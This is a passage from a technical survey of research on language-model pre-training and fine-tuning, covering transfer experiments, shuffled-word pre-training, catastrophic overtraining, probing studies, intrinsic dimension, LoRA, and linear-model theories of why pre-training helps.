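Even a tie is striking, since the standard model was pre-trained on 10 to 500 times as much text. Results on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, suggest one reason. Without pre-training, the network scored 50%, about what guessing would achieve, so it had evidently learned nothing from the labels. Every kind of pre-training fixed that. The failure looks more like the trouble Dai and Le had training LSTMs than like missing knowledge of English.

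The models also transferred to other tasks. Pre-training on one of the ten data sets gave more than half of the standard model's gain on another in 88% of cases. On GLUE the network scored 53.2 without pre-training and 79.4 with standard pre-training. It scored 74.3 after pre-training on 27 megabytes of AG News and 79.5 after Yahoo Answers. More text wasn't always better, as pre-training on 1.4 gigabytes of Amazon reviews led to only 66.1. MNLI's text, which is a list of sentence pairs, led to 78.3, but shuffling its sentences to separate the pairs caused a large drop. Having related sentences near each other seems to help in itself.

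The exceptions are the best evidence that wider knowledge does transfer. The standard model was clearly ahead on MNLI, Discovery, SQuAD and SWAG, which all involve relating sentences or knowing how situations usually unfold. With RoBERTa-base, pre-training on SWAG's own text provided only 41% of the gain that pre-training on books and Wikipedia did. Models pre-trained on different text also learned different things and made different mistakes, even where their scores were close. On MNLI, exactly one of the two models was right on 14.8% of the test pairs, compared with 6% to 7% for two models pre-trained on the same text.

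Krishna and colleagues cite GPT-3's results without fine-tuning as a clear sign that knowledge transfers from outside text, and they note that much larger models and collections could produce different results. A network with 14 million weights can't store much of Wikipedia, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of a large collection.

### Shuffled words

Text can lose most of its grammar and still be useful for pre-training. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words of every sentence in 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia so that no word kept its place. They pre-trained RoBERTa-base on the result, then fine-tuned it on normal text. A milder version kept some runs of four words intact and shuffled the rest. A harsher one drew each word at random according to its frequency, which removed all information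 about which words occur together. They also pre-trained a model on normal text without position vectors, which left it without information about word order.

| Pre-training | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| Shuffled, with some four-word runs kept | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| All words in each sentence shuffled | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
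| Words drawn at random | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 | 83.2 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 | 83.2 |
| None | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 | 82.0 |

Full shuffling lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on the tasks measured by accuracy. On QNLI, the shuffled model kept almost nine tenths of the gain from normal pre-training. Drawing words at random lowered scores by 18 points and left the model little better than one with no pre-training. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from statistics about which words occur together, a much simpler kind of knowledge than grammar. CoLA, the acceptability test, should be the most revealing task here, but its scores varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

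The model without position vectors did badly because it also lacked them in fine-tuning, so it could not learn word order from the labelled examples as the shuffled models could. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the downstream tasks need little information about word order, and that a model can learn most of it during fine-tuning. The results on PAWS are consistent with this, since the shuffled model still reached 89.7 on sentence pairs that often differ only in word order.

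Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models still held traces of the original word order. Some traces remained even when the text was shuffled after words had been split into fragments, because a sentence's length is related to which words are likely to be in it. They also found that various tasks outside GLUE need word order, often to a degree that fine-tuning can't supply. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested shuffled models on word analogies and found only slight differences, in both directions, which is less surprising because word analogies have little to do with the order of words in a sentence.

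Sinha and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about GLUE than about what ordinary models learn. A model pre-trained on normal text may have learned a good deal of grammar that GLUE hardly tests. But a high GLUE score is weak evidence that it has, since a model can reach most of that score without the grammar.

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words to measure how much text different skills require. Between 10 and 100 million words were enough for the models to represent most of the features of grammar and meaning in their tests. Common-sense knowledge, and the other skills behind good results on downstream tasks, needed far more. In the T5 study, Raffel and colleagues cut their web text from about 34 billion tokens to 34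 million and repeated it 1,024 times. The GLUE average fell from 83.3 to 79.6, so the model kept 78% of the gain from pre-training.

These studies are reasonably consistent with one another. A modest amount of almost any coherent text makes a network easier to train and teaches it which words go together, which is enough for much of text classification. Learning about the world takes a large and varied collection of text, and that knowledge helps most in inference, question answering and common-sense tasks. Broad knowledge transfers, but many of the benchmarks from 2018 required little of it.

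### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning harder

More pre-training text can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-1B, an open decoder with about a billion weights whose developers published copies from many points in its pre-training. They instruction-tuned these copies on the same requests and responses, choosing the learning rate that worked best for each. Before instruction tuning, the model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy did about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions than the copy from 2.3 trillion tokens. Overall, it was no better than the copy from 1.5 trillion tokens, which had half the pre-training.

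They call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only two or three percent. The effect also depended on the task and the model. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pre-training kept improving its score on images, although its general skills suffered. They found no such decline in OLMo's 7-billion-weight version at up to 3 trillion tokens. The ratio of text to weights might explain this. OLMo-1B was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per weight, against a commonly recommended 20, while the larger model was trained on about 430. If the ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-weight model would start to decline at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, so the question matters in practice, but none of these studies tested it.

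All the OLMo-1B copies come from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later copies differ from the earlier ones in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by pre-training small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. At first the base model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later it becomes fragile faster than it improves. As pre-training gets longer, perplexity after adding noise therefore falls and then rises.

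Fine-tuning had a similar effect. On two of six downstream tasks, longer pre-training eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at the task, even with the best learning rate for each. On four of the six, it eventually made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. A lower learning rate does less damage but can also leave the model worse at the downstream task.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate in pre-training. They argue that low rates let a model settle where its loss is sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights alter its predictions a lot. Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it at the end. Sharpness and forgetting both stayed flat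 during the constant phase and jumped when the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove the cause. The falling rate also can't fully explain the effect, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more text. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the two accounts may be compatible.

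The harm from overtraining depends partly on how the model is fine-tuned, so it is not a fixed defect of the base model. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B in three ways: the usual abrupt switch to instruction data, a gradual change from the pre-training loss to the new one, and mixing in some pre-training text throughout. Both alternatives to the abrupt switch reduced the harm while keeping good results on the instruction data.

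Other groups have found related effects, although none is a direct replication. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports instruction-tuning a 7-billion-weight model after one, two, three and four passes over the same text. The model did best after one pass and worst after four, with minimal differences among the later ones. This experiment repeated text instead of adding new text, and the paper suggests that ordinary overfitting may be the cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) used copies of BERT from different points in pre-training to measure how far small disturbances push fine-tuning runs apart. It found that more pre-training did not reliably make fine-tuning more stable, but it did not measure whether accuracy suffered.

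Overtraining conflicts less than it may seem with the many studies in which more text kept improving results. *EvoLM* (2025) points out that one of the main studies tested mostly base models, before any fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues also found that base models always improved with more text.

### Which gains survive instruction tuning

Developers usually choose their pre-training text by testing base models, often small ones, and assume that the best base model will still be best after instruction tuning. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *The Magic Correlations*, using nine mixtures of web pages, computer code and reference material. They pre-trained one model with 240 million weights and one with 1 billion on each mixture, instruction-tuned all 18 in the same way, and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after.

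For each benchmark and model size, they computed the correlation between the nine scores before tuning and the nine after. The average was about 0.5 for the small models and 0.6 for the larger ones. Scores on science and common-sense questions were fairly predictable, with average correlations above 0.5 at both sizes. Correlations were below 0.3 for WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and MultiRC, which has questions that draw on several sentences of a passage. For the small models the correlation on MNLI was −0.34, so mixtures that did better before tuning tended to do worse after it.

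With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many of the individual correlations are lower. The differences between groups of benchmarks are more believable than the correlation for any one benchmark. They also agree with the earlier experiments, in which a large collection added knowledge of the world and the sentence-pair tasks depended more on fine-tuning.

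The study gives another reason for caution about small-scale tests. Replacing general web text with pages chosen for their educational content raised inference scores by 5.0 points for the 240-million-weight models but lowered them by 4.4 points for the 1-billion-weight models. This reversal persisted after instruction tuning but was weaker. The educational text raised science-question scores at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

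## What changes inside a model during fine-tuning

Test scores measure how much fine-tuning improves a model but not how the network changed, so researchers compare its vectors and weights before and after. They have mostly found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers, leaves most of what the network learned in pre-training intact, and needs far fewer adjustable numbers than the network has weights.

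### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of a frozen network. To test whether a layer of BERT encodes parts of speech, they run BERT over sentences in which people have tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They then train the probe to predict each word's tag from the layer's vector for that word. If the probe tags new words accurately, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

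A probe's score means little without a comparison, because a probe can learn part of the task by itself. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, also probed a copy of BERT with random weights. The probe scored 83.9 at identifying parts of speech with that copy and 97.5 with the pre-trained BERT, so only about 14 points are evidence of what pre-training added.

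The main weakness of probing is that it can show that a network's vectors contain information, but not that the network uses it. A model could judge whether one sentence follows from another by counting shared words, even if a probe could recover the subject and object of every verb from the model's vectors. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models relied on word overlap instead of grammar, and Merchant and colleagues found that the grammatical information was still present after fine-tuning.

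### What the layers hold before fine-tuning

ELMo's first LSTM layer is slightly better for tagging parts of speech, and its second is slightly better for identifying word senses. Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer to tag parts of speech, and it was 97.3% accurate on the first layer and 96.8% on the second. For word senses, they averaged the vectors of all the labelled examples of each sense and gave each new word the sense with the nearest average. This method scored an F1 of 67.4 with the first layer and 69.0 with the second, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first sense listed in a dictionary.

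The same tests are relevant to Ruder's preference for language modelling over translation as a source task. Vectors from a translation network scored at most 93.3% on parts of speech and 64.7 on word senses, below ELMo on both. The translation network probably trained on much less text, so the difference in source task may not explain the gap.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, then tested whether this ordering of layers depends on the type of network. They trained a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network as bidirectional language models and probed every layer. In each network, parts of speech were clearest near the bottom, and phrase structure (the grouping of words into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on) was clearest at the same level or higher.

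Layers near the top were best at linking pronouns to nouns. In this test, each pronoun was matched, without any training, to the earlier noun whose vector was closest to its own, after some adjustment for the surrounding phrase. The best layers were right 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for choosing the first noun that matched the pronoun in number and 64% for the best system trained for the task.

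In all three networks, the layer that ignores context captured little besides spelling and word form. It could complete analogies such as "bird is to birds as goat is to goats", but did poorly on ones such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway". The most useful layers for downstream tasks were usually in the middle, because the top ones specialise in predicting words. Devlin and colleagues' tests with frozen features fit this pattern, as BERT's last layer did worse than the one below it.

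In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) tried to connect what a network learns in pre-training to its accuracy after fine-tuning. They hid one token at a time from BERT-6, a six-layer BERT, and recorded its wrong predictions. They linked two tokens if the network often predicted each in place of the other, and linked tokens formed clusters. One cluster contained all 12 months and also "can", because "may" is also a verb. Another contained compass directions. About 20,000 of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary were in no cluster.

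Tzach and colleagues then cut the network after each layer and trained a new output layer there. The table shows how often it predicted the hidden token, averaged over the vocabulary, and its accuracy after fine-tuning on FewRel, a set of sentences with 64 possible labels.

| Layers kept | Hidden tokens predicted | FewRel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 47% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 54% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 59% |
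| 4 | 22.7% | 60% |
| 5 | 28.4% | 63% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 64% |

The clusters also became cleaner in higher layers. But almost any skill improves with depth, so two measures rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other. A more direct test found no link, since the network classified FewRel sentences made of tokens it predicted badly just as accurately as sentences made of tokens it predicted well. Tzach and colleagues suggest that meaning survives because the wrong guesses are mostly close matches. That is doubtful for clusters of opposites or compass directions, since replacing "north" with "south" keeps the grammar but changes the meaning.

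### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: inference (MNLI), question answering (SQuAD) and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. They probed the network before and after fine-tuning. The last three columns show the change in the probe's F1.

| What the probe predicts | Random BERT | Pre-trained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
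|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 83.9 | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Types of phrase | 71.5 | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 77.8 | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | 89.6 | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| How two nouns are related | 39.0 | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so many of these changes could be noise. The largest change is a gain in recognising phrases after training on parsing, a closely related skill. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage BERT's ability to predict words, but it evidently leaves most of the grammatical information in place.

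Probes detect only the features that researchers think to test, so Merchant and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels. They took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of their vectors in one layer of the original BERT. They did the same for that layer of the fine-tuned model, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning kept the relative positions of the tokens.

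The lower layers barely changed. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model moved away from the original after layer seven, and the parsing model did so from layer four or five. The MNLI and SQuAD models' vectors changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences.

A second experiment confirmed that these changes matter for performance. When Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers and fine-tuned the rest, MNLI accuracy held up until they also froze the last two layers, while SQuAD needed more than three trainable layers. When they removed the upper layers instead, BERT did about as well as the full model with only three layers on MNLI and five on SQuAD. They conclude that most MNLI examples need fairly shallow processing.

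In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that, across five tasks, fine-tuning pushed the representations of examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their original arrangement. That would make it easier for the task head to separate the labels without requiring the network to learn a new way of representing text.

### The loss surface around a fine-tuned model

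Another way to study fine-tuning is to ask how the loss changes as the weights move. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, plotted the loss J of BERT-large on a flat slice through the space of its 345 million weights:

f(α, β) = J(θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀))

Here θ₀ denotes the pre-trained weights, θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning on the task, and θ₂ the weights after fine-tuning on a different task. The point α = 0, β = 0 is the pre-trained model, and α = 1, β = 0 is the model with weights θ₁. For networks trained from scratch, θ₀ denotes the random initial weights.

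On all four tasks, fine-tuning ended in a wide, flat loss valley, and the loss fell fairly smoothly on the way there. Training from scratch took a rougher path to a narrower valley. A wide valley helps because the loss on new examples differs slightly from the loss on the training examples, and this small shift does little harm there. On MRPC, Hao and colleagues continued training for 20 epochs after the usual five, and the model stayed close to where it had been and performed about as well.

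These plots show two directions out of 345 million, and Hao and colleagues judged the width of the valleys largely by eye. Starting from a pre-trained model also doesn't guarantee a good valley. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the same kind of surface for failed fine-tuning runs, which had ended in a different valley where the training loss was still high.

Hao and colleagues also tested which layers mattered by resetting a third of the fine-tuned network at a time to its pre-trained weights. The table gives accuracy on development data.

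| Task | Fine-tuned | Bottom 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Top 8 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Resetting the bottom layers made little difference, which agrees with Merchant and colleagues' results. Resetting the top layers reduced MNLI accuracy to the level of guessing among three labels. The pre-trained top layers could still hold information useful for inference, since Peters, Ruder and Smith had matched fine-tuning on MNLI with a new network on top of frozen BERT. Accuracy fell because the task head had learned to work with the fine-tuned vectors, which the reset layers no longer produced.

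### Whether fine-tuning removes abilities or covers them

A fine-tuned model that can no longer do something may have lost the ability, or may still have it but no longer use it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this with small Transformers whose abilities they could control. In the main experiment, they pre-trained a network on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. Nearly all the counting examples involved counting the letter a, and one in a thousand involved counting b. They then fine-tuned the network to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a.

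The network seems to have solved this by counting the a's and adding one, since it did well on new strings that kept the pattern and badly on strings that didn't. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability the network still has. The evidence for the wrapper comes from three tests.

1. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's, and its accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell.
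2. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the network's vectors, although the network no longer gave that answer.
3. When Jain and colleagues trained the network to count a's again, it was perfect after about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had pre-trained on counting b instead needed 4,500, and a higher learning rate. When b had been more common in pre-training, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

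The result depended on the learning rate. The first two tests worked best with a rate 100 times lower than in pre-training. With a rate only ten times lower, the probe recovered less, so fine-tuning at too high a rate can damage the model.

They repeated the experiment with a language model trained on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and tried three ways of fine-tuning it to stop writing twists. Only one worked well, reducing twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as a model that had never trained on them. The other two left twists in between 31% and 69% of stories. The model fine-tuned with the successful method kept a trace of the ability, which gave it a modest head start in relearning. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, it used them in 44% or 56% of its stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the model that had not seen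 them before. After 3,000 steps the two were about equal.

Developers often fine-tune models to stop them from producing harmful text, and Jain and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally undo this. Their experiments show that wrappers can form, but they don't establish how common wrappers are in large models, because the networks were tiny and the counting task made a shortcut unusually easy.

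### How few numbers a task needs

If fine-tuning makes only small changes, it should be possible to describe them with few numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few. Instead of training all D weights of a network, they trained a vector z of only d numbers and computed the weights from it:

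θ = θ₀ + Pz

θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, and P is a grid of D rows and d columns that the researchers fill with random numbers and never train. Suppose a network has three weights, θ₀ = (0.5, −0.2, 1.0), and d is 1. If P is (0.3, −0.6, 0.1) and training sets z to 2, the weights become (1.1, −1.4, 1.2). Training can choose how far to move but only along the line that P defines. With z at zero, the network is exactly the pre-trained model.

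The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trained values, d, that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning is 85% accurate, the target is 76.5%. A random matrix P converts the d values into changes to all the model's weights. Storing P for RoBERTa-large with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random projection that a computer can apply without storing the matrix. They also used a few of the d values to scale the change in each layer.

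| Model | MRPC (3,700 examples) | QQP (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

Training just 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, to reach the 90% target on MRPC. That target is less demanding than it sounds. On a task where a good model is about 90% accurate, the target is only 81% accuracy, and always giving the more common answer on MRPC already scores about two thirds.

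Comparisons of intrinsic dimension between models are more informative than the absolute values. A task's intrinsic dimension is roughly how many numbers fine-tuning must adjust to learn it well. Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pre-training, although none of the tasks were part of pre-training. Harder tasks had higher intrinsic dimensions. Across many published models, larger ones generally had lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC.

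This suggests why a few thousand labels can be enough to adapt a network with hundreds of millions of weights. After pre-training, the labels only have to determine a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues express this as a bound on the error on new examples, where m is the number of labelled examples:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

The O hides a constant, so the bound doesn't predict an actual error rate, but it shows the effect of d. With 3,700 examples and d = 207, the square root is about 0.24. If d were replaced by all 345 million weights of BERT-large, it would be about 305, which is too large to limit an error rate that can't exceed 1 anyway.

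The bound applies only to models trained through the random projection. Ordinary fine-tuning can move every weight in any direction, and nobody had proved that it stays close to such a small subspace. The result therefore shows that a small adjustment is enough for a reasonable score, but it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes only a small adjustment.

### Adapters and LoRA

Developers use the same idea to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. They insert small trainable blocks, called adapters, into each layer of a frozen network. An adapter reduces a token's vector to fewer numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to full size and adds it to the original vector. An adapter that goes from 768 numbers to 64 and back has 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, ignoring a few constants. Putting two in each of BERT-base's 12 layers adds about 2.4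 million weights, or roughly 2% of the network.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) inserts no new blocks but adds a correction to existing grids of weights:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is a frozen grid of weights from the pre-trained network. If it is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so the correction has 12,288 trainable weights, about 2% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pre-trained model. Applying LoRA to the query and value grids in all 12 layers of BERT-base adds 24 corrections with 294,912 weights in total, under 0.3% as many as the network has. A developer can store one set of corrections per task and use a single copy of the network for all of them.

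LoRA trains many more parameters than the intrinsic-dimension experiments do, but it also learns the directions in which the weights change, whereas the experiments set them randomly through the projection matrix P. LoRA aims to match full fine-tuning, while the experiments only have to reach 90% of its score.

Full fine-tuning can change how a weight matrix responds to all 768 directions of its input vector, while a rank-8 correction, BA, can change its response to only eight. If the input has no component along those eight, BA adds nothing and the matrix gives the same output as before.

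The low-rank restriction did not hurt sentiment classification when Uddin and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, and Šuppa and Kopčan got their best results from a low-rank update. Both tasks were small and focused. LoRA is more likely to perform worse than full fine-tuning when the new data contain more than its few weights can store, such as a large body of text in a new language. Tasks like parsing, which changed more of BERT's layers, may also need a higher rank.

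### How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the vectors

The studies of BERT adapt a network to one task. Current models go through several stages of general training after pre-training, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how each stage changes the spread of a model's vectors. They collected the last token's vector for about 10,000 texts, found the main directions in which the vectors vary, and computed each direction's share pᵢ of the total variance. The effective rank is

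exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the variance and three others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Li and colleagues studied two families of open models with up to 12 billion weights and found that the effective rank collapsed at first during pre-training, then grew two- or threefold, then shrank again. The models learned which short sequences of words are common while the rank was growing, and most of their improvement on factual questions came as it shrank again.

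They then followed an 8-billion-weight model, based on Llama 3.1, through three further stages. The effective rank rose during instruction tuning and during preference training, which uses pairs of responses and makes the one people preferred more probable relative to the other. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates the model on solutions it was already likely to produce, which reduces variety. They describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the fall in effective rank may accompany the loss of variety without causing it.

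Their work also shows that a model can need many directions in its vectors even if adapting it takes few numbers. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in the vectors of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, its accuracy was 96.6%.

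## Mathematical theories of why pre-training helps

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta's bound shows why a small adjustment needs few labels, but it assumes that pre-training has already brought the network close enough for a small adjustment to work. To explain why pre-training does that, theorists have to assume some relationship between the source and downstream tasks. With such an assumption they can prove theorems, though mostly about networks and data far simpler than BERT and English.

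### An easier start or a narrower choice

Researchers had two explanations for why pre-training helps before anyone pre-trained a large language model. The first is that training from random weights gets stuck, and pre-training gives the network a better starting point. If so, a pre-trained network should reach a lower error on the training examples. The second is that a large network can fit the training labels in many ways, most of which work badly on new examples, and pre-training narrows the choice. In that case, test error should fall even if training error stays the same or rises.

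In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested both on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They pre-trained the networks one layer at a time without labels. In one version, each layer had to reconstruct its input from a copy with some values set to zero. They then fine-tuned the whole network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 labelled digits.

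With two hidden layers, pre-training cut the test error from 1.77% to 1.37%. To check whether the sizes of the pre-trained weights explained the improvement, Erhan and colleagues drew random starting weights with the same distribution of sizes, which gave an error of 1.69%. So most of the benefit came from the particular combination of weights.

Most of Erhan and colleagues' other experiments supported the view that pre-training helps by narrowing the choice of solutions. Across 400 random seeds, pre-training didn't reliably lower the training loss of networks with two or three hidden layers, but among networks with the same training loss, the pre-trained ones had lower test loss. Pre-training made very small networks worse, as expected of an extra restriction, and the usual penalties on large weights gave much smaller gains. An earlier experiment had found lower training error after pre-training,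 but it stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues let training continue, the pre-trained networks had higher training error but lower test error.

An ordinary restriction matters less as labeled data grows, because the data rule out bad solutions anyway. But in the largest experiment by Erhan and colleagues, which used 10 million distorted digits, the advantage of pre-training did not shrink. The pre-trained network also did better on the training examples, as the first explanation predicts. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the earliest examples push the weights into a region that later training can't leave, so the starting point keeps its influence however much data follows. Consistent with this, they found that replacing the first million examples changed the final network more than replacing a later million usually did.

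They warn that other data sets might lead to other conclusions, and later results vary. He, Girshick and Dollár found that object detectors without pre-training caught up with pre-trained ones once they had enough labels and training time, so pre-training does not always give a lasting advantage. In language, Krishna and colleagues failed to train a network on PAWS from scratch, which fits the first explanation better.

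### Counting unknowns

The second explanation is easiest to see in a linear problem, where the error can be calculated exactly. Suppose each answer is a weighted sum of 1,000 input numbers, with unknown weights, plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares picks the weights that best fit the examples. If there are 2,000 examples, each with independent noise, a fit with 1,000 free weights absorbs 1,000 of the 2,000 pieces of noise. The excess error, or the error beyond the unavoidable noise, is therefore σ² × 1,000/2,000 = 0.5σ² per example.

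Now suppose pre-training has found ten features, each a combination of the inputs, and the answer is a weighted sum of them. Only ten weights remain unknown, so the excess error is σ² × 10/2,000 = 0.005σ², a hundred times smaller.

Both figures are for new answers at the same 2,000 inputs. On new inputs, learning from scratch does even worse, while the error with ten features barely changes. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) gives the excess error of learning from scratch with n examples, d unknowns and normally distributed inputs as σ²/(n/d − 1), when n is larger than d and both are large. Here that is 1.0σ².

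The ten features may also miss part of the answer. If the missing part adds an error of 0.1σ², more labels cannot remove that error, because no weighting of the features can express the missing part. The table gives the excess error on new inputs, in units of σ².

| Labelled examples | From scratch | Ten features with the whole answer | Ten features missing 0.1σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.106 |
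| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.102 |
| 11,000 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.100 |

Training from scratch becomes more accurate than using the incomplete features at about 11,000 examples. In general, this happens roughly when n/d − 1 is greater than σ² divided by the error caused by what the features leave out. Noisier labels increase the number of examples needed, and worse features reduce it.

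Tahir and colleagues analyzed a network of linear layers that first learns a source task from unlimited data and is then adapted to a target task. Each task is defined by a set of weights, which gives a direction in the space of inputs, and θ is the angle between the two directions. If pre-training starts from very small random weights, the network learns a single feature, the direction of the source task. If only the last layer is then trained on the target task, the error settles at sin²θ, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. At an angle of 60 degrees, the error never falls below 0.75.

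Fine-tuning all the layers avoids this permanent error, but the benefit of pre-training can still disappear. With fewer examples than unknowns, fine-tuning beats training from scratch if the angle is less than 60 degrees and does worse if it is more. With more examples than unknowns, the two give identical results, because only one set of weights fits best and training finds it from any starting point. A deep nonlinear network has many good solutions, so its starting point can still affect the result, as it did in the digit experiments.

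The comparison is biased toward pre-training in one respect. The network trained from scratch has no penalty on large weights, so its error becomes enormous when the number of examples is close to the number of unknowns. In that range, even a completely irrelevant pre-trained feature gives a lower error than training from scratch. In Tahir and colleagues' simulations, adding the usual penalty removed that effect.

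They also proved that standard measures of the distance between source and target data need not predict whether transfer works. Transfer depends on whether the learned features can express the target. That may be why ImageNet was a better source for camera-trap photographs than a more similar collection. The evidence for the theory comes from linear networks and two-layer nonlinear ones trained on artificial data, not from language models.

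### Learning features from many tasks

In this example, one source task gives one feature, so a network needs more source tasks to find ten. Jonathan Baxter worked out in the 1990s what a learner gains from additional tasks. His paper *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) assumes an environment that produces related tasks. The learner samples several and looks for a hypothesis space, a restricted set of candidate solutions, that contains a good solution to each of them. Baxter proved that if such a space works well on enough sampled tasks, it will also work well on new tasks from the same environment.

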